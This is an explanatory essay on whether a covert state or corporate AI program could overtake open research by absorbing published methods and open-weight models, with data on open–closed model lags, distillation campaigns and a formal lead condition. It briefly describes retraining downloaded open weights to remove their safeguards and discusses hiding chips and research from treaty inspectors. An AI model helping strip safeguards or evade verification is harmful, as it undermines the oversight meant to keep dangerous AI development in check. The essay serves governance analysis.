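# Can a secret AI program get ahead of open research by absorbing it?

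## What does the parity argument claim?

A covert AI program develops artificial intelligence while its owners hide the program's existence or true purpose from other states or from inspectors. It might be a state laboratory with an unregistered data centre, or a well-known company doing work that it denies. AI researchers publish much of what they find, and several companies give whole models away, so a covert program can use the same papers and models as everyone else while contributing nothing in return, which economists call free-riding.

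The parity argument is that a covert program can catch up with open research by borrowing from it but can get ahead only through its own work, and that only a program trying to get ahead has much reason to hide. If this is right, open publication does little to help the secret programs that other states should fear. Otherwise, open papers and models continually help whoever cheats.

Turchin took the opposite view in *Narrow AI Nanny*, which considers how a nuclear power's intelligence service might use AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states. Turchin argues that a secret government organisation could absorb other people's advances with no legal duty to share its own, and so "would always outperform the current state of public knowledge". Turchin adds that governments have already used this kind of advantage to dominate cryptography.

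The parity argument has no comparable founding text. Its parts appear in different places, and the closest published argument comes from business. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that the real gap between Chinese and American AI is between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cite. He said a country that only imitates will always be a follower, and he wanted China to become a "contributor instead of freeriding". Liang was talking about commercial companies that work in the open, and the parity argument applies the same idea to secret programs.

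### Why a hidden program would matter

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the dangers that might lead states to restrict the most advanced AI: people losing control of it, malicious actors misusing it, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule. Any agreement to restrict it must account for cheating, because limits slow only the developers who obey them. If every complying developer stops making progress, even a small, slow hidden program can overtake them, given enough years.

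People who draft such agreements take this possibility seriously. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect every party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects. A state program comes first among the likely violators in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). This program is highly competent at security, may own secret data centres and may be unknown to the inspectors.

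The forecasters behind Plan A, a scenario for a US–Chinese agreement, allow for about 1.5% of existing AI chips staying hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they calculate that a secret program using those chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast on the plan, also say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, still counts covert projects among the major risks of a slowdown, but ranks them below the collapse of the deal.

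### What anyone can take

Published papers come first. In 2017 Google researchers released *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* described in 2024 how the paper's wide circulation sped up the development of language models, including OpenAI's GPT, and how Google and OpenAI had since grown quiet about their best work. Papers are still being published, but the leading companies hold back more of their research than they once did.

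A secret program can also use openly available code. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted in 2017 that software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for others, and that they can be copied at very low cost. Bostrom also mentioned that staff and interns carry ideas to new employers, even without publication.

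Open research's largest contribution to a secret program is the trained model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish open weights from full open source, which would also include the training data and code. Most "open" releases leave some of that out, so a user can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

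Open weights also suit a covert program because a release cannot be undone once copies are circulating, and the program can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

This list does not include chips, electricity, skilled staff or the weights of closed models. A program could try to steal those weights, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* treats theft by adversaries as a serious danger, but the parity argument is about free-riding and does not cover theft. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to classify, because someone with an ordinary paid account could in principle distil a closed model that its owner never meant to share.

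### Compute and what it buys

Scher names compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of AI progress. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test or run models. A training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations in it. A stock of chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

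Two developers with identical chips can train models of very different quality if one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields from a given amount of compute. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which lets us compare a program that has more chips with one that has better methods.

In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers might be behind the international leaders by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, and by another factor of two in how well they used data. The two factors multiply, so by his estimate a Chinese developer would need four times the compute for the same result.

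Suppose, for illustration, that a leading open developer trains a model with 100 units of compute, and that a covert program has hidden enough chips for 10 units.

| Program | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open developer | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Covert program using every published method | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Covert program four times less efficient | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
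| Covert program with a tenfold private advance | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A private advance is an improvement that a program has found and open research has not. In this example, the covert program would need a private advance worth a factor of ten just to train a model as good as the open developer's, because reading every paper does not make up for having fewer chips.

If the open developer releases its weights, the covert program can download the product of all 100 units without using any of its own. It can then run and adapt a model that it could never have trained, but the download doesn't give it the capacity to train the successor.

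The multiplication also oversimplifies by using one efficiency figure for a method at every scale. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important algorithmic improvements give different benefits at small and large scales. A method that makes a huge training run ten times more efficient may help much less on a few hidden chips.

### Three different lines to cross

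Everything in the argument depends on what the covert program is level with, or ahead of.

The open frontier is the best that any outsider can obtain, counting both published methods and downloadable models. Parity here means having the same capability as the open frontier. A company may release a model's weights but not the training recipe, in which case a free-rider gets the capability without learning how to produce more of it.

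The overall frontier is the most capable AI that anyone has, including closed and unreleased models, and it is ahead of the open frontier. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by a matter of months in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers argues that the true frontier is further ahead still, in internal models that the public and outside auditors never see. A covert program could therefore be ahead of public knowledge, which is all that Turchin's claim requires, and still trail several companies.

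A ceiling is the limit that an agreement sets, and it may lie below either frontier. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By their figures, two models that anyone can already download exceed that: DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Their proposal would still let people use existing models, but a program that trained its own model just to match DeepSeek-R1 would use about four times the permitted compute. It would not need a vast data centre, because a thousand H100s, each performing about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of peak speed, would reach the ceiling in about a month.

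The parity argument starts from a claim that is close to a truism if the secret program is compared with the open frontier. If the program is compared with the overall frontier, the argument understates how far behind a free-rider is. If the standard is a low ceiling, the argument may fail immediately, because parity already violates the ceiling.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument can take a fairly exact form.

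1. Free-riding yields at most what others have published.
2. A program content with that has no need of secrecy.
3. A program that wants more must do its own research, and there borrowed work no longer helps.
4. So open research does little for the secret programs that matter most.

Step 1 rests on the fact that nobody can copy an unreleased result. In practice, a copier usually gets less than everything that has been released. Liang remarked that technology has no secrets but that replication takes time and money. Bostrom similarly noted that the originators of new ideas have an effective monopoly for a while, even when they publish at once. The absorption delay is the time between a result's publication and a program's effective use of it, and the free-rider is below parity during that time.

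This step still has a gap. Relying on what others have published limits a free-rider's methods, but methods are only one input. Bostrom observed that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences in performance come from compute and data. A program with more of either than any open developer could pass the open frontier without a new idea. A program seems unlikely to have more compute while it has to hide its chips. Whether it could have more data is less clear, since the agencies Turchin had in mind collect a great deal that no company can see. A program might also combine published methods in a way no one else has tried, though whether that counts as borrowing or research is partly a matter of definition.

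Step 2 is plausible because secrecy makes a program harder to run. Bostrom noted that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A hidden program can't offer that, and it also has to keep its chip purchases, power use and staff from drawing attention. Nobody would accept these difficulties for models that any student can download. But a government may want to hide something other than the level of its technology, such as what it uses an ordinary model for or chips it is saving for later. Under a low ceiling, it would have to hide even an imitation.

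The argument depends mostly on step 3, which joins two claims of unequal strength. The first is that a program must do its own research to pass the open frontier, which is true almost by definition if better data and more compute are set aside. The second is that borrowed work stops helping at that point, and this does not follow. Bostrom described a race in which the winner "adds a single final insight to a shared corpus of ideas". In a fully closed world, each group would have to make every discovery itself, and a large group's advantage would be more than proportional to its size. With a shared corpus, a group's chance of winning might be roughly proportional to its size, which improves a small group's prospects. Open research would then bring a small secret team close enough to win with its own final insight.

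How large the last step has to be is an empirical question. Scher reports an estimate by Barnett (2025) that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, a cluster small enough to escape detection. Scher also warns that many ideas that work in small experiments disappoint at scale, and that large tests are easier to notice. Human researchers may not remain the constraint, since Scher expects AI systems to take over a substantial share of the research. If downloadable models can do useful research, they would help a covert program move past the frontier as well as reach it. Small, secretive teams have also conceived radical innovations before, including satellites and the internet, according to *Secret Innovation*, a study of research in national security agencies.

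In his interview, however, Liang argues that closed development gives only temporary protection, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. A private advance may therefore stop being an advantage once open researchers find the same thing themselves. To stay ahead, a covert program would have to keep making new advances faster than the open field, which is much harder than making one.

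A government that accepts the conclusion in step 4 has little reason to restrict papers or open weights for fear of secret programs, and would do better to look for hidden chips and research teams. But the words "that matter most" are justified only if the danger begins above the open frontier, and the first three steps do not support that assumption. If a model that anyone can download is already good enough to help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon, a secret program that never gets past parity may matter a great deal.

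## How far ahead of open models do closed developers stay?

Outsiders cannot measure a secret program, but they can observe the leading closed developers, which do much of what such a program would do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can read every open paper and download every open model, while keeping their own best weights and much of their research private. This makes them a natural experiment. If adding private work to open work produces a lead over the best open models, these companies should have one.

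Most measurements from the past year or so put closed developers' lead over open models at three to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

### Measuring the lag

A single test is a poor way to compare models over several years, because strong models get nearly everything right on an old test and weak ones get almost nothing right on a new one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model, choosing the values that together best fit all the known results. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on this scale, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

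If each model has a single score, one rising line can show the best closed model to date and another the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in time, and the vertical distance is the gap in points. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that since January 2023 the lag had averaged 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and the gap had averaged 7 points. The gap had sometimes closed. For about seven weeks in 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

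Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the earlier average covers nearly three years and only capability levels that open models had already reached, while the later one covers five months.

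*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and dates an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier version, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

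The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared. Any estimate of the lag therefore depends on when it is measured, and is smallest in the weeks after a big open release.

### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. But the uncertainty around each score is several points, so the two may well count as level under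 the 5% rule. Epoch AI put Llama 3.1-405B level with the frontier, while Raschka put it 71 days behind.

The measured gap also depends on the index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had given the model 55 points, twelve days before Moonshot released its weights. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1 and the leading OpenAI and Google models scored 53 each. Raschka used a different scale from the same company because the tests behind its main index change between versions. On that scale, Kimi did no better than match Fable 5.1.

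Public tests probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, so Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public questions more aggressively than closed developers do. On 17 benchmarks, the lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The most recent lags in 2026 were roughly four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Some of that difference may be an artefact of how the private tests are run. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

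People also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open developers took to match the closed model that began each one. Open developers took 8.5 months for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and 4.8 to 6 months for agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. The paper concludes that the catching-up time halves with every era. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, saw a steady gap of about six months and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap appears to have been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1.

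Part of this conflict comes from measuring against different closed models. An open developer can match the first model of an era sooner than before and still be no closer to the newest one. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. At the agent-era pace, they release about three more models in the five months an open developer takes to match one.

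A model that scores higher on tests may still be worse to work with. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attributed this partly to the better software around Fable and largely to the limits of the tests. Private tests and everyday use both suggest that closed developers lead by more than the three or four months in the headline figures. Six to ten months is probably a better estimate.

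### Models that outsiders never see

All these measurements leave out the stronger models that closed developers have not released. AI Frontiers gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which the company planned to keep unreleased for months. Commercial caution and safety testing both delay releases. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Fable, in mid-February 2026, which would make the delay 114 days.

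Adding 114 days to the 93 that Raschka measured gives roughly 207 days, or nearly seven months, though the delay differs from model to model. A comparison between companies would also have to account for the time that open developers hold on to their own finished models. That adjustment doesn't apply to a free-rider, which can't download a model until its weights are released. The gap between the open frontier and the overall frontier is therefore some months longer than the published lag, whichever estimate one uses.

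### What open models owe to closed ones

A lag of several months is short given how much the closed companies spend, and Lambert admits that many specialists expected a wider gap. The lag may be short partly because open developers learn directly from closed models through distillation.

The name "distillation" comes from a 2015 technique in which a small model learned to match the probabilities that a large one assigned to its possible answers. Closed developers don't give customers enough information for that, so a rival has to work with finished text. Its engineers write a large set of prompts, send them to the stronger model, discard the poor answers and train their own model to predict the good ones. They also try to extract the reasoning that the stronger model wrote before answering. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the data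 would be very hard to train on without this reasoning.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early and modest case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs, which is close to the first step of the parity argument.

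Companies have worked on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of making more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per exchange, the total would be 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training set for Olmo 3, a fully open American model, had about 20 billion. Moon's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in September. China rejected them, according to ABC News' *China hits back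 at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

These figures measure the volume of copying but not its effect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the best attempt to estimate that effect, examining whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by other means. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models. The table gives their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a wider set of mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses at each step.

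| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of its teacher's ability on MATH but loses more than half of it on the other two tests. A developer can therefore save much more compute by distilling one narrow skill than by distilling the whole range. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and describes the evidence as patchy. R1 is an open-weight model, so a covert program could repeat this distillation offline, without opening an account anywhere.

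Distillation may also be becoming less useful. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can start the process but can't replace it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used to train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest open models of mid-2026, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

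Opinions on how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation divide roughly by side. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively without it, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt the independent companies most. Training two otherwise identical frontier-sized models, one with the closed models' outputs and one without, would settle the question, but nobody has published such an experiment. Until then, a several-fold saving from distillation is a reasonable guess for the recent past and perhaps a high one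 for the future.

Open developers also learn from closed ones without using their models. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others know the effort is worth making. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. Epoch AI cites both cases and notes that these developers had limited information to work from.

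The open frontier therefore depends partly on work that closed companies did in private. A covert program that downloads the best open model gets some of that work indirectly, even though it was never published. If the closed companies stopped selling access to their strongest models, the open frontier would probably advance more slowly, and so would every program that free-rides on it. Closed developers also use open work. They still follow the academic literature, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

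### Secret methods or more chips?

Closed companies differ from open developers in more than the research they keep private, so their lead doesn't measure the value of that research alone. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, by Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. By August 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Closed companies also see how customers use their products. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes training directly on users' feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed companies could dominate.

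Compute might explain the whole lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold each year. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the chips would then be twelve months behind, which is longer than any of the lags above. If that growth rate is roughly right, either the closed companies' secret methods add little to the advantage they get from their chips, or open developers are compensating through distillation and good engineering.

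Individual models fit this pattern. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and a speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On these estimates, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Any unpublished knowledge OpenAI had in August 2025 did not stop a much poorer company from nearly matching GPT-5 within six months.

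Closed developers with fewer chips are a useful comparison because they too can borrow freely from open research and choose what to publish. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed model released in April 2026, scores 149.1, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 from the same month. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that keeping the model closed put Alibaba ahead of the open frontier, even though Alibaba is a very large company with no need to hide.

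Companies also choose whether to be open, which weakens the comparison as a natural experiment. A leading developer has an advantage to protect, while a trailing one can win users and attention by giving its model away. The Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, and Meta, once the best-known champion of open weights, has moved towards closed releases. Some of the correlation between being closed and being ahead may therefore arise because leaders choose to close their models, not because closing them produces a lead.

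The record still partly supports the first step of the parity argument, that free-riding yields at most what others have published. The companies that stay ahead all do a great deal of research, and most of their compute goes to experiments. Developers that depend more on copying have repeatedly drawn close without taking a lasting lead. Epoch AI also argues that copying and distilling mainly help a developer with less compute catch up, and that, of the ways it can raise its efficiency, only innovating faster than its rivals gives it a chance of overtaking them. Copying also requires experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even a follower that can read everyone else's papers has to find out for itself what works.

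The limit is not absolute. A student model can surpass its teacher, Lambert points out, if its makers choose the data well and work quickly. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, from which, in Lambert's account, it had learned much of its ability. Choosing the data well is a kind of research, so the example does not refute the first step, but it suggests that a borrower might need only a modest contribution of its own to move ahead. Turchin's claim that a secret organisation would always outperform public knowledge is harder to defend. The richest closed companies have nearly always been ahead of the open frontier, but in summer 2024 even they had no significant lead among released models, by Epoch AI's measure.

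These results are hard to apply to a covert program, which would have the same access to open work as the closed companies but almost none of their other advantages. It could not sell its models to pay for chips, learn from millions of users or recruit openly. Its lead should therefore be smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and it may have no lead.

A covert program would have one advantage over closed companies, which give away part of their lead whenever they sell access. Rivals can question the product, train on its answers and see what is possible. A covert program with no customers would avoid this exposure, so open developers would have to reproduce any private advance without a model to distil or even the knowledge that the advance existed. The few months that closed companies typically hold their lead are therefore a poor guide to how long a hidden lead would last.

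## When do borrowed and private advances add up to a lead?

Knowledge flows into a secret program but not out. If the program only borrows, the first step of the parity argument holds, at least for methods. But a program that borrows every open method and then makes one discovery of its own has all the open methods plus one more. If it had as many chips as the open developers and absorbed their work without delay, any useful discovery would put it ahead.

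A real program would probably have fewer chips, get borrowed methods late and miss some altogether. How much private research it needs to get ahead depends on the size of these handicaps, which a short calculation can combine.

### The condition for a lead

Suppose the algorithmic efficiency of open research grows at a steady rate g. After t years it has grown by a factor of e^(g·t), where e is the base of natural logarithms (ln). If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. The best open developer's effective compute is its physical compute, C_O, multiplied by e^(g·t).

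A secret program starts with the same methods and has physical compute C_S. It absorbs a share φ of open progress, and each result takes d years to come into use, so by year t borrowing has raised its efficiency by a factor of e^(φ·g·(t − d)). Its private advances raise it by a further factor of e^x. The program leads when its effective compute is the larger of the two:

C_S · e^(φ·g·(t − d) + x) > C_O · e^(g·t)

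Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, and the condition becomes:

x + ln(C_S/C_O) > (1 − φ)·g·t + φ·g·d

On the left, x measures the private advances, and ln(C_S/C_O) is negative if the program has less compute than the open developer. On the right, (1 − φ)·g·t is the open progress that the program never absorbs, which grows every year. The last term, φ·g·d, is the open progress that the program will absorb but hasn't yet, which stays constant.

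The condition applies when each side trains its models from scratch. A program that starts from a downloaded open model can take the lead by improving it slightly, and keep the lead until a better open model appears.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. The illustration below assumes slightly slower growth, a tripling each year, and an absorption delay of three months. The 67% figure comes from AI 2040, the scenario project that includes Plan A. It is its forecasters' very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public.

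| Program's compute relative to the open developer's | Share of open progress absorbed | Years since the start | Private advance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | Any | Factor of 1.3 |
| One tenth | 100% | Any | Factor of 13 |
| Equal | 67% | 2 | Factor of 2.5 |
| One tenth | 67% | 2 | Factor of 25 |
| One tenth | 67% | 5 | Factor of 74 |

With equal compute and full absorption, the program needs only a factor of about 1.3 from private advances to make up for three months of open progress. With a tenth of the compute, it needs ten times as much, a factor of about 13, which would take open researchers more than two years at this pace. If the program absorbs only 67% of open progress, the requirement also grows by about 44% a year. Even if its staff read every paper, the program loses ground when its private advances grow more slowly than that.

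The delay matters less than the compute. Doubling the delay to six months raises the requirement from 13 to 17 for a program with a tenth of the compute and full absorption. Using Whitfill and colleagues' growth rate instead of a tripling raises the 25 in the table to 28.

A secret program can also lead without any private advance if it has enough extra compute. If it absorbs all open research with a three-month delay, it needs about a third more compute than the best open developer to get ahead. A well-known company or state laboratory that hides only the purpose of its work might have that much.

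### Absorbing research takes research

The share φ and the delay d depend partly on what the program does. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the title term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability comes largely from what the firm already knows, and that firms often acquire it as a by-product of their own research. In their model, a firm cannot absorb its competitors' results passively, and its own research both adds to its knowledge directly and increases how much it can learn from others. For a secret program, spending on research would therefore raise both x and φ.

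Cohen and Levinthal tested this through firms' spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it when there is a lot to learn and learning is hard. The test used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s and a survey asking research managers which sciences mattered in their industries. Firms spent a larger share of sales on research where basic sciences, such as physics and chemistry, were more relevant. Applied sciences, whose results need less work before a firm can use them, had no such effect overall. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect more like that of a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because it was advancing so fast, since a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with a faster field.

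This evidence is indirect, because it shows how much firms spent, not how much they learned. If the explanation for computer science is right, though, it should apply even more strongly to AI today. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, because it no longer recognises which developments matter. They called this lockout. A government that hoarded chips, did no research and waited for others to publish the answer would risk lockout too.

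Secrecy is likely to make absorption harder. Cohen and Levinthal say absorptive capacity includes knowing who has useful expertise inside and outside the organisation, and hidden researchers can't easily phone a paper's author to ask why a method fails. In fast-moving, uncertain fields, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many employees to outside ideas instead of relying on one gatekeeper, but a security officer would want few such contacts. They also cite evidence that project groups communicate less with outsiders the longer they stay together. Recruiting experts helps only slowly, because newcomers need time to learn how the organisation works.

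Copying is expensive even for capable firms. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. A secret AI program might pay much less, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing, and anyone can copy published code or model weights almost for free. It might pay more to copy a method that its inventors described only in outline.

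Legal barriers would hardly slow the program down. Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 patented products in Mansfield's sample. Mansfield also found that companies were more reluctant to send new production processes abroad than new products, because it is harder to tell whether a foreign firm is illegally copying a process. Training methods are processes too, and a secret program that used somebody else's would have no product on sale to reveal it.

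These studies suggest that a program doing no research of its own would gain much less than the maximum step 1 allows. They are also evidence against step 3. Cohen and Levinthal argue that learning existing knowledge and creating new knowledge depend on much the same abilities. The staff who can use the latest papers are therefore the most likely to improve on them.

### Late progress and lost progress

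Economic historians have studied how whole countries borrow technology. Marx wrote that industrialised countries show less developed ones their future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, accepted this only in a broad sense and argued that latecomers can develop differently, partly because they can borrow technology that the pioneers had to invent.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why countries can grow faster the further they are behind the technological leader. When the leader replaces an old machine, it gains only as much as technology has improved since it bought that machine. A follower's old machine was already out of date when it was new, so the follower gains more from replacing it. This advantage shrinks as the follower catches up.

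Abramovitz noted that the simple form of this theory predicts smaller differences between countries but no change of leader, which is very close to step 1. Data for 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979 support the first prediction, because the countries that started with the lowest productivity tended to grow fastest. The rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, though Abramovitz warned that the sample contained only countries that had successfully industrialised. The second prediction failed, because the United States overtook Britain towards the end of the nineteenth century. Over the whole period, the other countries on average made no net gain on the United States.

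Abramovitz attributed the long American lead partly to size. The most promising methods of the time required large-scale production, capital and natural resources, which the United States had in abundance, so a smaller country could understand these methods but gain less from them. A program with a few hidden chips would have the same difficulty if the best published training methods help mainly in very large runs. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) similarly considers mismatches between frontier technologies and the needs of firms in countries behind the frontier. A small program's useful φ may therefore be low even if its researchers understand everything they read.

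The history of catching up also points to a weakness in the lead condition. A constant φ of 67% means that the program never gets the other third of open progress. But in Abramovitz's account, countries that could not use the leader's methods at first had a larger backlog to draw on, and grew faster once they could use it. If a secret program likewise absorbed the difficult third after a two-year delay, the program with a tenth of the compute would need a private advance of 25 from the second year onwards, and the requirement would never climb to 74.

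Some progress may never reach a free-rider, which might, for instance, have to produce its own data, because AI 2040's forecasters treat better datasets as less likely to leak than better model architectures. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* presents an economic model of a country in this position, where technology flows in from abroad but people have to build their skills at home. In the model, the country never overtakes the technology frontier. Depending on policy and starting conditions, it either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a minimal level that no longer depends on it.

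### How long a private advance lasts

Abramovitz pointed out that leaders learn from followers too. A secret program can keep open researchers from learning from it, but its lead still shrinks whenever they find one of its results for themselves.

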